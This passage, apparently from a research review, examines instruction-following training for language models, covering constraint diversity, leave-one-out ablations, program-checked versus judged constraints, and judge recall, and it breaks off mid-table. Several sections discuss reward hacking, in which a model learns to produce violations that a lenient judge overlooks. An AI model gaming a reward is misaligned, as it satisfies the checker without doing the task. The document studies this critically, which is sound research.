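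But more than variety changed. ScopeInstruct, like IFBench, has many constraints on particular sentences, paragraphs or words, so a small set of such constraints might have worked as well as a varied one. Self-BLEU also measures wording, so phrasing the same word limit in fifty ways could improve a dataset's score. Wen and colleagues' main ablations change the reward and the verifier but not the variety of constraints. They could test the effect of variety by training on prompts from only a few of the 144 combinations, with the same total size and the same mix of scopes.

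On the ScopeInstruct data, DPO reached 32.0 percent on IFBench with the smaller model and 33.7 percent with the larger one, about 16 and 17 points below GRPO with the fraction reward. The 1.3-point gap between DPO and GRPO in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment therefore seems a poor guide to how the two methods compare on new constraints.

*VISA* (Zeng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the pool of constraints for tasks with images, starting from 76 handmade types. A language model looked at each image, proposed new constraints that suited it, and supplied a way to verify each one. A new type joined the pool only after its verification method passed a test. After 126 rounds, the pool had 310 types. Most of the new ones appeared in the early rounds, and growth then almost stopped.

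| Category | Types at the start | Types added |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes of things in the image | 5 | 105 |
| Spatial relations | 1 | 70 |
| Structure of the response | 13 | 53 |
| Format | 23 | 1 |
| Keywords and word choice | 16 | 0 |
| Style | 11 | 2 |
| Counting objects | 1 | 1 |
| Four others | 6 | 2 |

Three categories account for 228 of the 234 additions. The effective number of categories fell from 5.2 at the start to 4.3 at the end. This uses the formula for the effective number of rules, with each category weighted by how many types it contains. By this measure, the pool became less balanced while the number of types quadrupled.

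Zeng and colleagues used the pool to make about 15,700 training examples for Qwen3.5-4B. On MM-IFEval, a test of instruction following with images, supervised fine-tuning on these examples raised the average score from 60.8 to 63.9 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 64.9 percent. Training on an existing dataset of 23,000 examples left the average at 60.8 percent.

Their ablation adds parts of the system in steps, none of which changes only the number of constraint types. A simple pipeline that generated and filtered examples in a single pass scored 60.2 percent. Repairing failed examples raised this to 61.2 percent, and adding a memory that steered the system towards rare and difficult constraints raised it to 63.1 percent. The remaining parts together brought it to 63.9 percent. On the 300 prompts that test constraints on the response, this last step added only 0.1 points,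 and the rest of its gain came from 100 prompts that mostly test visual understanding.

MM-IFEval does not test unseen constraints here either, because Zeng and colleagues based their original 76 types partly on the constraint families in that benchmark. The model may also have had little to learn from the new types. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B already met 94.4 percent of the constraints in the training prompts. It failed most often on counting (11.6 percent), word choice (10.2 percent) and format (8.1 percent), and the automatic search had added only two new types to those three categories combined.

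## Removing whole categories of constraints from training

Researchers also use leave-one-out experiments to measure the value of diverse training constraints. They drop one category of constraints from the training data, retrain the model from the same starting point, and test it on the missing category. If the score falls a lot, the model needed direct training on that category. If it falls only a little, training on the other categories may have carried over, or the model may just have been good at the missing category before training. The published experiments suggest that models need direct training on length and keyword constraints, while much of the apparent transfer to other categories could be skill that the models already had.

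### Separating transfer from earlier skill

Three scores on the missing category would separate the two explanations: the starting model's score (s₀), the score after training on everything else (s₋), and the score after training on everything (s₊). The share of the gain that the other categories can supply is:

share transferred = (s₋ − s₀)/(s₊ − s₀)

For example, the full recipe of Pyatkin and colleagues raised Tülu 3 8B from 68.6 to 89.3 percent on IFEval's length constraints. If training without length constraints brought the model to 80 percent, training on the other categories would account for 11.4 of the 20.7 points, or 55 percent. The method cannot measure transfer to a category where the model already scores near the maximum. On format constraints, the same model went from 94.2 to 99.2 percent. IFEval has 157 format constraints, so the gain is about eight constraints, and chance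 differences on two or three would change the share by about a third.

Removing a category of constraints also removes data, especially when prompts contain several constraints. Suppose each prompt has three different templates drawn from IFEval's 25, four of which concern length. Deleting every prompt that contains a length constraint would remove 42 percent of the data, including much of the practice with other categories. Researchers could instead delete only the length constraints, but the remaining prompts would then have fewer constraints each, which may itself lower the scores. A control run that drops the same amount of data at random would show how much of any fall in scores comes from having less training data.

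### Length, keywords, case and format

Pyatkin and colleagues removed four of IFEval's nine constraint categories from training, one at a time: length, keywords, format and letter case (such as answering entirely in capitals). They started from Tülu 3 8B after DPO and measured the effect on IFEval. Removing length or keywords lowered the score most. Removing letter case or format made little difference, and the model still scored 89.65 percent.

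That score corresponds to 485 of IFEval's 541 prompts. The full recipe passed 14 more, for a score of 92.2 percent. But the same starting model also scored exactly 89.65 percent after GRPO training in the comparison with DPO, where no category was missing. Leaving out case or format therefore either lowered the score by 2.6 points or didn't change it, depending on which run is the right baseline.

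The starting scores suggest that the model could already follow many case and format constraints before training, which is a simpler explanation than transfer from the other categories. The last column of the table estimates how many constraints the model would fail if nothing transferred, so that a removed category stayed at its starting score while the others improved as usual.

| Category | Constraints in IFEval | Before training | After full recipe | Extra failures with no transfer |
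|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 143 | 68.6% | 89.3% | 30 |
| Keywords | 163 | 79.3% | 95.4% | 26 |
| Case | 89 | 82.9% | 92.0% | 8 |
| Format | 157 | 94.2% | 99.2% | 8 |

Each additional failed constraint can make at most one more prompt fail. If there were no transfer, removing length constraints from training would lower the overall score by up to 5.5 points, removing keyword constraints by up to 4.8, and removing case or format constraints by up to 1.5. Pyatkin and colleagues found the same pattern, in which removing length and keywords lowered the score most and removing case and format barely mattered, so their result would be expected even without transfer between categories.

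It doesn't rule out transfer either. If removing length constraints lowered the overall score by only 2 points, the other categories would have supplied more than half of the usual gain. Checking this would require the score on length constraints alone, but Pyatkin and colleagues discuss only the effect on IFEval as a whole.

Two details make the experiment a weak test of unseen constraints. Each category was removed only from the last stage, and Tülu had already been trained on it in earlier stages. Pyatkin and colleagues also do not state whether the 29 IFTrain templates stayed in the training data. If they did, the run without IFEval's keyword category still included IFTrain's rules about including, excluding and repeating words. The drop in performance from removing that category would then suggest that even closely related templates are poor substitutes for each other.

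### Categories missing from VerIF's training data

The per-category results in *VerIF* are more encouraging. The paper's training data has no counterpart for five of IFEval's categories: case, punctuation, language, beginnings and endings, and combinations (such as giving two separate responses). Reinforcement learning raised the strict IFEval score of the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 from 68.4 to 84.5 percent. Scores clearly improved in every category except language, which was already at 100 percent, and beginnings and endings. The model therefore improved in three of the four uncovered categories where it had room to do so.

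Prior practice again probably explains part of the result. The starting model had already trained on Tülu 3's persona data, which accounted for almost 20 points on IFEval. Repeated sampling also suggests that the model had more skill than its single-attempt score showed. With 64 attempts per prompt, the share of IFEval prompts it passed at least once was over 20 points higher than its single-attempt pass rate. Reinforcement learning may have made the model use an existing skill more reliably, without teaching it anything new about commas or capital letters.

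*VerIF* includes a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, that did not go through Tülu's fine-tuning. Its overall score rose by almost as much, from 59.9 to 75.6 percent, which makes it less likely that the gains depend on Tülu's earlier training. However, the overall score combines covered and uncovered categories, and a large improvement on length and keywords could account for much of the rise.

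The training data may also have included some constraints from the categories considered uncovered. A language model produced most of the training constraints by describing features of existing responses, and everything other than length, format and keywords counted as a soft constraint. A rule about capital letters could therefore have entered the data as a style constraint. Searching the training set for such rules would be an easy way to check.

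### Training on only one kind of verifier

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*, removed nine or ten constraint types at once. Their dataset has 29,939 prompts and 19 constraint types. A program checks nine of the types, and a language model judges the other ten. An average prompt has 4.8 program-checked constraints and 8.6 judged ones. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on both kinds, on only the program-checked ones, and on only the judged ones, then tested each resulting model on both kinds.

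The dataset began with Tülu 3's persona data. Programs and a language model listed constraints that each response already satisfied, and other models rewrote the request to include them. Four models then wrote new responses and voted for the best one. The test has four levels of difficulty, with 5, 10, 15 or all of the available constraints per prompt. A response gets credit for program-checked constraints only if it meets all of them, and the same rule applies to judged ones.

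Guo and colleagues report that the model trained only on judged constraints did worse on program-checked constraints than the model trained on both kinds, but "clearly" better than a model trained on the original persona data. The model trained only on program-checked constraints also did worse on judged constraints than the model trained on both, particularly at the harder levels, but better than the persona model. They conclude that removing one kind of constraint from training does not cause a "catastrophic drop" in performance on that kind.

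The scores of the persona model and the model trained on both kinds show how much room there was for these differences.

| Constraints per prompt | Judged, persona data | Judged, both kinds | Program-checked, persona data | Program-checked, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0% | 86.0% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 70.5% | 78.5% | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 15 | 55.5% | 63.5% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| All | 42.0% | 52.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
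| Average | 62.8% | 70.0% | 10.8% | 12.5% |

On program-checked constraints, the averages of the persona model and the model trained on both differ by less than two points. If the judged-only model beat the persona model but fell short of the model trained on both, its average must lie within that gap. At two of the four levels, the persona model outscored the model trained on both, so the judged-only model could not have scored above the first and below the second. This is very weak evidence that training on judged constraints helps with program-checked ones.

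The gap on judged constraints is wider, averaging just over seven points, which leaves more room for real transfer in that direction. Better responses alone don't seem to explain the gap, although the four models that wrote them were strong. A version that combined improved responses with unimproved instructions averaged 27.0 percent over all the test's scores, almost the same as the persona data's 26.96 percent and well below the full dataset's 30.54 percent, so the added constraints seem to matter. But this check used both kinds of constraints together, so it does not show that program-checked constraints alone improved the model's handling of tone or style.

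The two kinds of constraint also overlap. The conference version of *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the constraints in two smaller variants of the dataset, one with at most 10 constraints per prompt and the other with at most 15. In both, about 26 percent of the judged constraints concern format, length, keywords or numbers. If the full dataset is similar, the judged-only model was still trained on constraints such as word counts and required phrases, though a language model worded them and no program checked the results.

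The number of constraints per prompt is another confound. Unless Guo and colleagues compensated for the removal, the program-checked run had about 36 percent as many constraints as the full run, and the judged-only run had about 64 percent. In a separate experiment, their models did best when test prompts had about as many constraints as the training prompts. A model trained on about five constraints at a time would therefore be expected to struggle with fifteen of any kind, which could explain why the program-checked run fell furthest behind at the harder levels. A fairer comparison would give all three models five constraints per prompt.

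### Earlier results for and against transfer

An earlier experiment had found signs of transfer. In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced InstructCTG, a method for training a model on five categories of constraint: keywords, syntax, meaning, style and length. They took existing sentences, used language-processing tools to identify the constraints each one satisfied, and wrote those constraints as instructions. This gave them a million training pairs per category, plus another million with two to five constraints each. They fine-tuned T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, for 100,000 steps.

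They left political slant, humour and politeness out of training, and report strong generalisation to these unseen constraints when the model also saw a few examples. Training still included closely related constraints. Political slant belongs to the same category as sentiment and topic, and politeness to the same category as formality and offensiveness, so the test used new templates in known categories. The examples also help, because a model can imitate five polite sentences without having learned to interpret an unfamiliar instruction.

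*From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports the main negative result. The researchers trained LLaMA2-13B-Chat on 1,467 requests with IFEval's constraints, usually three to five per request. The model wrote a response to each request, a program found the constraints it had missed, and GPT-3.5-turbo revised the response to meet them one at a time. The researchers trained one version of the model on the final responses with supervised fine-tuning. For another version they added DPO, with the final response as the preferred one and the earlier drafts as the rejected ones. They also mixed in 10,000 ordinary conversations to preserve general abilities.

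Fine-tuning raised the score on IFEval, whose constraints were in the training data, from 29.9 to 46.2 percent, and adding DPO raised it to 48.2 percent. He et al. then used FollowBench, where a language model judges most of the constraints. Five of its categories each contain a single kind of constraint, and a sixth mixes several kinds in each prompt.

| FollowBench category | Prompts | Before training | Fine-tuning | With DPO |
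|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 125 | 41.6% | 40.8% | 43.2% |
| Example | 200 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Format | 150 | 58.0% | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| Situation | 110 | 42.7% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Style | 150 | 84.0% | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| Mixed | 85 | 25.9% | 38.8% | 36.5% |

He and colleagues concluded that models trained on certain constraints "can hardly generalize to unseen constraints directly". The table supports a slightly milder conclusion, that the training probably did little for unseen constraints and may have harmed style. In the five single-kind categories, six of the ten scores fell and four rose. Two independent scores on 150 prompts must differ by roughly 9 points to be distinguished from noise, and only the 10-point fall on style after fine-tuning was that large. Even this result is uncertain, because FollowBench builds each prompt by adding constraints to an earlier one, so the results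 are not independent.

The mixed category improved by up to 13 points, or only 11 prompts. This gain too could be partly luck, but it fits the training data, which also combined constraints from different categories. The model may have become better at keeping track of several requirements without learning to meet any particular new one. Scores also rose on CELLO, a Chinese test with mostly different constraints, from 40.2 percent to 56.1 percent with fine-tuning and to 44.2 percent with DPO added. The negative conclusion therefore applies to single kinds of constraint, not to every new test.

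### Why the results differ

One obvious difference is the quality of the training responses. Only 35 percent of the corrected responses in He and colleagues' data met every constraint in the prompt, because correcting a response to meet one constraint could make it break another. Fine-tuning on the rest partly taught the model that it could ignore instructions. *InstructCTG* derived each constraint from a finished sentence, so the sentence nearly always met the constraint. *VerIF* uses reinforcement learning and gives less reward to a response that breaks a constraint.

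Quality can also matter more than quantity within one dataset. When He and colleagues trained on only the 515 examples whose responses met every constraint, the model scored 44.6 percent on IFEval, close to the 46.2 percent from training on all 1,467 examples. Training on a random 515 gave 39.0 percent. They did not repeat the FollowBench test with the cleaner set, so it is unclear whether faulty responses also limited transfer.

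The distance between training and test constraints also differed. Formality is much closer to politeness than word limits are to writing in a given style. Starting skill may have affected whether scores rose or fell. LLaMA2-13B-Chat already passed 84 percent of the style prompts, so its score had more room to fall than to rise, and training on responses corrected for commas and word counts could easily have made its writing worse.

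In *RECAST*, Guo and colleagues compared training on Tülu's persona data with training on ordinary conversations from ShareGPT. The persona data covers the same IFEval constraints as He and colleagues' data, with about twenty times as many examples. On FollowBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.4 percent after training on the persona data and 45.4 percent after training on ShareGPT. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 56.9 and 49.1 percent. This advantage is weak evidence that He and colleagues simply used too little data, because it probably did not come from training on IFEval's templates. The persona data did not improve Tülu 3's score on IFEval-OOD. Its responses also came from GPT-4o, and better responses could improve a model's content and style whatever constraints the prompts contained.

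A researcher could separate these causes by training three models on He and colleagues' 1,467 prompts: one on their corrected responses, one on responses that meet every constraint, and one with reinforcement learning. If the last two improved in FollowBench's single-kind categories, faulty responses were the problem. If none did, the constraints were probably too different.

### Which categories need their own data

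| Category | Result without direct training | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Length, keywords | Largest losses on IFEval | Needs its own data |
| Beginnings and endings | No clear gain in *VerIF* | Probably needs its own data |
| Case | Small loss on IFEval, clear gain in *VerIF* | Other categories may be enough after earlier practice |
| Punctuation, combinations | Clear gains in *VerIF* | Other categories may be enough after earlier practice |
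| Format, language | Little or no room to improve | Unknown |
| Style | Possible loss after training on IFEval's constraints | Needs its own data, or at least monitoring |

The case for including length and keyword constraints in training is the strongest, because the model got worse without them even though it had trained on them in earlier stages. This is possibly because many of these templates require the model to count as it writes. Avoiding commas or capital letters only requires applying one simple rule at every word, so a general habit of checking the instructions may be enough.

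The qualification about earlier practice matters for punctuation. In He and colleagues' tests, LLaMA2-13B-Chat never avoided commas when asked to, and GPT-3.5-turbo did so only 18 percent of the time. A model with no practice at avoiding commas might not learn to do it from training on word limits and keywords. *VerIF*'s results for Tülu don't show whether one would, because Tülu's earlier training had covered the rule.

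A better experiment would start from a model that has not been trained on IFEval's templates. The version of Tülu 3 that Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned without the persona data is a good candidate, since it has plenty of room to improve on IFEval. One run with all nine categories and nine runs that each leave out one category would take about ten days on eight GPUs, at the speed of Pyatkin and colleagues' training. Reporting every category's score for every run would produce a nine-by-nine table of which categories help which. The table could reveal one-way effects that an overall score would not show, such as training on keyword constraints helping with length constraints but not the reverse.

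## Whether adding constraints that only a model can judge helps

Adding soft constraints, such as a formal tone, makes training data more varied, but the language models that judge them make more mistakes than the programs that check hard constraints. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, argue that accurate rewards matter more than varied constraints. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that adding soft constraints to hard ones brings almost no overall gain when the judge misses most violations.

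### Hard-only, soft-only and mixed training

The experiments used VerInstruct, the set of 22,000 prompts that *VerIF* introduced. Zeng and colleagues trained four models with GRPO on VerInstruct's hard constraints, its soft constraints or both. Programs checked the hard constraints and Qwen3-32B judged the soft ones. A response earned a reward only if it met every constraint.

The researchers then ran each model on five tests. Programs grade IFEval, IFBench and Multi-IF, which extends IFEval's constraints to three-turn conversations in eight languages. FollowBench and CFBench also include soft constraints. The table gives each model's average score over the five tests.

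| Model | Before training | Soft-only | Hard-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.56 | 55.18 | 57.85 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.98 | 62.43 | 64.70 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 61.54 | 62.37 | 61.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.65 | 44.11 | 46.50 | 46.74 |

Hard-only and mixed training each scored higher for two of the four models, and no gap was larger than 0.6 points. This fits the body of the paper, which calls the two "on par", but not the abstract, which describes hard-only training as consistently better. Soft-only training was worse than both for every model.

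Averaging over the four models shows where the differences lie.

| Test | Before training | Soft-only | Hard-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 78.5 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 81.9 |
| Multi-IF | 56.7 | 59.1 | 63.5 | 62.8 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 27.7 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| FollowBench | 63.0 | 66.1 | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| CFBench | 43.3 | 45.8 | 47.0 | 48.3 |

Soft-only training fell behind mainly on the three tests that programs grade. On FollowBench, all three kinds of training did about equally well. Mixed training did best on CFBench, where soft constraints should help most, but its lead over hard-only training comes from just two models, with gaps of 2 and 3 points. The standard error of a single score on CFBench's 1,000 prompts is about 1.6 points, so this lead could easily be noise.

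The hard-only result is still striking because, according to *VerIF*, the hard constraints in VerInstruct cover only length and keywords. Training on those two categories raised scores on both tests with soft constraints, and adding the judged constraints raised them little further, if at all. The soft set includes all the format constraints, even though a program could check some of them.

In *VerIF*, 22.3 percent of the constraints are hard. Zeng and colleagues stress that hard-only training used just 22.3 percent of the data, but that figure is a share of constraints, not prompts. An average prompt has 6.2 constraints, about 1.4 hard and 4.8 soft, so very few prompts can have contained only hard constraints. The researchers probably deleted the soft constraints from mixed prompts. If so, the hard-only model may have trained on nearly as many prompts as the mixed one, with far fewer constraints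 in each. The comparison therefore changes the kind of constraint, the amount of data and the number of constraints per prompt at once.

### How a lenient judge misleads training

To measure the accuracy of the rewards, Zeng and colleagues had three experts label responses to 100 prompts from IFEval and 100 from CFBench. The program agreed with the experts on 96.0 percent of hard constraints, while Qwen3-32B agreed with them on 74.5 percent of soft ones. The difference was larger in recall, the share of violating responses that the checker catches. The program's recall was 81.2 percent on hard constraints, and the table shows the recall of four judging models on soft ones.

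| Judge | All constraints in one call | One constraint per call |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.1% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.3% | 39.3% |

These figures are rough. If about half of the 100 soft prompts had a response with a violation, the margin of error on Qwen3-32B's 20.9 percent is about 11 points either way. Even the top of that range, about 32 percent, is far below the program's recall.

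Suppose a model writes eight responses to a prompt, and four meet the constraints. A checker with 81.2 percent recall catches about three of the four bad responses. After GRPO's scaling, those three get relative scores of −1.29 and the other five get +0.77, so training mostly favours the good responses. A judge with 20.9 percent recall catches only about one. The other three bad responses then get the same +0.38 as the good ones, and training makes them more likely. If the judge's misses are independent, it catches none of the four in 39 percent of such groups, so all eight responses pass and the model learns nothing from them.

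If the judge misses violations at random, that would mainly slow training, but consistent misses do more damage because the model can learn to produce the violations the judge overlooks. For example, if the judge accepts any text with a few long words as "formal", the model will learn to add long words.

Zeng and colleagues believe reward hacking occurred. During training, the soft-only model earned rewards about 4 percent higher than the hard-only model, but it scored about 2 percent lower on the tests. However, a lenient judge gives higher rewards even to a model that never exploits it, so the gap in rewards is weak evidence of reward hacking. Better evidence would come from having people label responses from several points in training, to see whether the judge's scores rise while the human labels don't improve.

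A larger test confirms that judges miss violations. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,011 responses to 842 instructions, with human labels for most of the constraints. It rates judges' detection of violations by F1 score, which is high only if a judge catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Qwen3-32B scored 0.336, QwQ-32B 0.455 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.681, while people who had not worked on the labels scored 0.744. The models fell furthest behind people on two categories of constraint, style and the situation a response has to fit.

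Wen and colleagues also found that judges ranked responses less accurately when prompts had more constraints or when stronger models wrote the responses. A judge that is good enough at the start of training may therefore become less reliable as the model improves.

### Testing accuracy and diversity separately

The cleanest experiment in *Precision over Diversity* keeps the hard constraints the same and makes their rewards less accurate. With probability p, Zeng and colleagues replaced the checking program's result with a pass, regardless of the response. Scores generally fell as p rose, although values up to 10 percent did no harm. This is good evidence that inaccurate rewards can spoil training on a fixed set of constraints.

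They then estimated how much noise of this kind would match the judge's errors. On IFEval, the hard-only, soft-only and mixed models scored within half a point of one another at 50 percent noise. They conclude that the accuracy of the reward, rather than the diversity of the constraints, determines performance. But the added noise is random, while a judge's errors depend on the response, so equal recall doesn't make the two equally harmful. IFEval also favours the hard-only model because it contains many length and keyword constraints. The account of CFBench is hard to follow because the paper concludes that noisy hard-only training fails to generalise, even though the hard-only model is well ahead there.

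In their experiment on diversity, Zeng and colleagues increased the number of constraints in each prompt, not the number of constraint types. Scores for both hard and soft constraints rose at first and then declined slightly. A prompt with five length and keyword rules is more complicated than a prompt with one, but a dataset of such prompts doesn't cover a wider range of constraint types, which is what matters for unseen constraints.

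Extra constraints also make an all-or-nothing reward harder to earn. A model that meets each constraint 80 percent of the time, independently, earns the reward on 80 percent of prompts with one constraint and 26 percent of prompts with six. This scarcity of rewards could explain lower scores. In Pyatkin and colleagues' runs, which gave credit for each constraint met, every run with combined constraints beat the run without them.

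The paper's title therefore goes further than its evidence. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues write that expanding diversity is beneficial "but only when premised on high reward precision". They don't test this, though they could easily use their noise method to train on 10 or 40 hard templates, with accurate or noisy rewards, keeping the number of prompts and constraints per prompt the same in all four runs. The appendix would be right if 40 templates beat 10 only when the rewards were accurate, and the title would be right if the number of templates made no difference with either kind of reward.

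### The attention analysis

Zeng and colleagues also ask why training on word counts and keywords would help with soft constraints. They measured how much attention the trained models give to each part of the prompt, meaning how heavily the network weights those words as it writes. On IFEval, the hard-only model's attention to the constraints fell (−0.46) and its attention to the request rose (+0.38). The soft-only model showed the opposite pattern (+0.36 for the constraints and −0.40 for the request). Shifts on CFBench were similar. They conclude that accurate rewards had taught the hard-only model a general skill of following instructions, so it needed to attend less to the constraints.

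The measurements are consistent with that explanation, but also with others. If the researchers made the two datasets by deleting constraints, soft-only prompts had more than three times as many constraints as hard-only ones. A model trained on long lists of constraints might just learn to attend more to such lists. Attention weights also don't show whether a change in attention caused a change in performance. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is only qualitative and that they have no measure of the general skill.

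### The filtered dataset

Zeng and colleagues keep some soft constraints in their training method. They first train briefly on the full dataset, for example for five passes, and delete every prompt for which no response ever earns a reward. They then limit each prompt to one soft constraint.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | IFBench | CFBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-only | 31.6 | 49.0 | 57.9 |
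| Mixed | 29.6 | 51.0 | 57.3 |
| After deleting prompts | 38.1 | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| After also limiting soft constraints | 40.1 | 57.0 | 64.8 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the full method raised the average to 70.6, compared with 65.0 for the mixed data. It also cut the time per training step from 19.6 to 8.2 minutes, because the judge model had much less text to process.

These are the largest gains in the paper, but most of the improvement probably has little to do with accurate rewards. Deleting prompts accounts for 5.5 of the 7.5 points gained over the mixed data. Removing prompts on which every response fails leaves more training time for useful ones. This can matter a lot when the reward requires every constraint to pass. If a model meets each of six constraints 60 percent of the time, all eight of its responses fail on about 68 percent of prompts. The deletion also doesn't correct for a lenient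 judge, because a prompt stays in the dataset if the judge wrongly passes any of its responses.

Limiting the soft constraints addresses the judge's weakness, and it added another 2.1 points. The final dataset, which still included soft constraints, beat the hard-only data by 6.9 points. But the final dataset was filtered and the hard-only data was not, so the gain may not come from mixing the two kinds. A filtered hard-only run would show whether the remaining soft constraints contributed anything.

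### An opposite result from the same data

*VerIF* compared rewards for training the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 on VerInstruct, and rewarding only the hard constraints gave the worst results.

| What earned the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Hard constraints, checked by programs | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Soft constraints, judged by QwQ-32B | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
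| All constraints, judged by QwQ-32B | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Hard by programs, soft by QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |

Rewarding both hard and soft constraints beat rewarding only hard ones by 13 points on CFBench. Even rewarding only soft constraints did better on IFEval than rewarding only hard ones.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that *VerIF* seems to have changed only the reward, not the prompts. A prompt might ask for a humorous tone and at most 100 words, while the reward depended only on the word count. The model could then learn that tone doesn't matter, which would explain why its CFBench score fell from 63 to 59. The prompts in Zeng and colleagues' hard-only data presumably contained no soft constraints to ignore. This suggests that developers should leave a constraint out of training prompts if they can't reward it.

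The experiments differ in other ways too. *VerIF* averages the results for hard and soft constraints, so a response can earn partial credit, and it uses QwQ-32B, which caught more violations than Qwen3-32B in both sets of measurements. *RECAST* also got its best results from training on both kinds of constraint, although its runs differed in the number of constraints per prompt.

### Whether better judges change the result

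When *VerIF* replaced QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't reason at length before answering, the IFEval score fell to 76.9, even though programs still checked the hard constraints. The CFBench score fell by only a point.

*VerIF* also compares two judges of the same size, a seven-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning on about 130,000 judgements by QwQ-32B. Training with the fine-tuned judge gave better results on most tests, but not all. It led to a FollowBench score of 68.8, compared with 62.0 for the untuned judge and 68.6 for QwQ-32B. On CFBench, however, the untuned judge did slightly better, with 72 against 70.

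Properties of a judge other than its accuracy also matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models on open-ended medical and scientific questions, using a list of criteria to judge each answer. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-20B, improved seven of eight test scores, mostly by small amounts. Having GPT-OSS-20B rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false also improved seven of eight, although its judgements became less accurate. Ratings produce fewer ties, so GRPO can rank more of the responses in a group. The graded reward in *ScopeIF* may have helped for the same reason.

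Zhang and colleagues found, as Zeng and colleagues had, that judging all criteria in one call usually made judges less accurate and small judges more lenient. Training on those judgments produced worse models in 10 of 16 comparisons. The recent *Rufus-Air* training recipe scores each condition separately and gives a reward only if all of them pass. This requires more calls to the judge when the conditions are soft, but it is a simple way to catch more violations.

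Programs and judges can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied only the reward, keeping the prompts and training budget fixed. Their 13,000 prompts included 5,000 from VerInstruct. With judged rewards alone, a seven-billion-parameter model rose from 57.1 to 65.7 percent on IFEval and from 13.4 to 19.3 percent on IFBench. Adding program checks raised the scores to 69.2 and 21.3 percent. Weng and colleagues did not test program checks alone, so their results don't show whether adding a judge to program checks helps.

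Yoon and colleagues tested the second question. Training on program checks alone improved only 14 of 45 scores on three tests that use judges. They then added a small bonus for responses that a judge rated above the judge's average rating. By my count of their published scores for two models, the bonus beat program checks alone on 14 of 18 scores when a larger model was the judge, and on 10 of 18 when the starting model judged the versions trained from it.

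The bonus shows that a judge can be useful, but it rewards general quality and adds no new constraints, so it doesn't show that soft constraints broaden what a model learns. Both judges also lowered the score for format, the skill closest to the training constraints.

*LIFT* (2026) reports a similar benefit from judging content. It compares training on IFTrain with training on a new dataset, whose reward also depends on whether the response does what the request asks. Each dataset helped most on the tests that resembled it, but only the new one also improved results on outside tests that use judges. Qwen2.5-7B showed more reward hacking when trained on IFTrain than on the new dataset. A version of the new dataset with simple, IFEval-style constraints also avoided the problem, which suggests that the content check, not the more elaborate constraints, made the difference. However, the requests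 in the two datasets came from different sources, which may account for part of the effect.

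## Transfer from format rules to requests about content

IFEval, IFTrain and IFBench consist almost entirely of rules about the form of a response. Users also ask for particular content, developers give models standing instructions in a system prompt, and a request from the start of a conversation may still apply ten messages later. Training on many format rules doesn't seem to teach a model to follow instructions in general. In most published experiments, it doesn't improve how well the model follows these other kinds of instructions, and the model's answers often get worse.

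### Three tests with wider constraints

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 1,645 conversations, divided into complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier messages, and system prompts. Human experts wrote the prompts and a list of criteria for each one, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion.

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) presents ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions with four types of constraint: words, format, meaning and usefulness. The benchmark also combines constraints into sequences and conditions, such as answering in English only if a painting contains an animal.

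*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has 273 conversations of up to ten turns. It tests whether a model keeps to an instruction from the first message, remembers details about the user, edits the right version of a text, and stays consistent with its own earlier answers. Language models judge all or part of each test. *MultiChallenge* gave its judge one narrow yes-or-no question per conversation, which raised the judge's agreement with human raters from 36 to 93 percent.

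### IFTrain against LIFT-Train

*LIFT*, which AI21 Labs published in October 2026, provides the most direct comparison. In its tasks, a model writes a document on a given topic, usually from an outline, and each constraint applies to a single section. In one example, the history section of a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships has to explain the tournament's origins, discuss its significance, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. A judging model checks the first two constraints, and programs check the last two.

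The same formula gives both the test score and the training reward:

score = 0.1 × share of outline requirements met + 0.9 × share of all other constraints met

*LIFT* says that a response with perfect formatting and no real content scores close to zero, but its formula can score such a response much higher. This is because 90 percent of the score depends on format rules as well as content. A section written in German that repeats "tournament" three times and explains nothing would meet two of its four constraints. If every section did the same and the outline was right, the document would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A document that also had the requested content would score 1, so training still favours it.

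The training set, LIFT-Train, has 34,258 examples built from fewer than 4,000 Wikipedia topics. AI21's researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for 180 steps on either LIFT-Train or IFTrain. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
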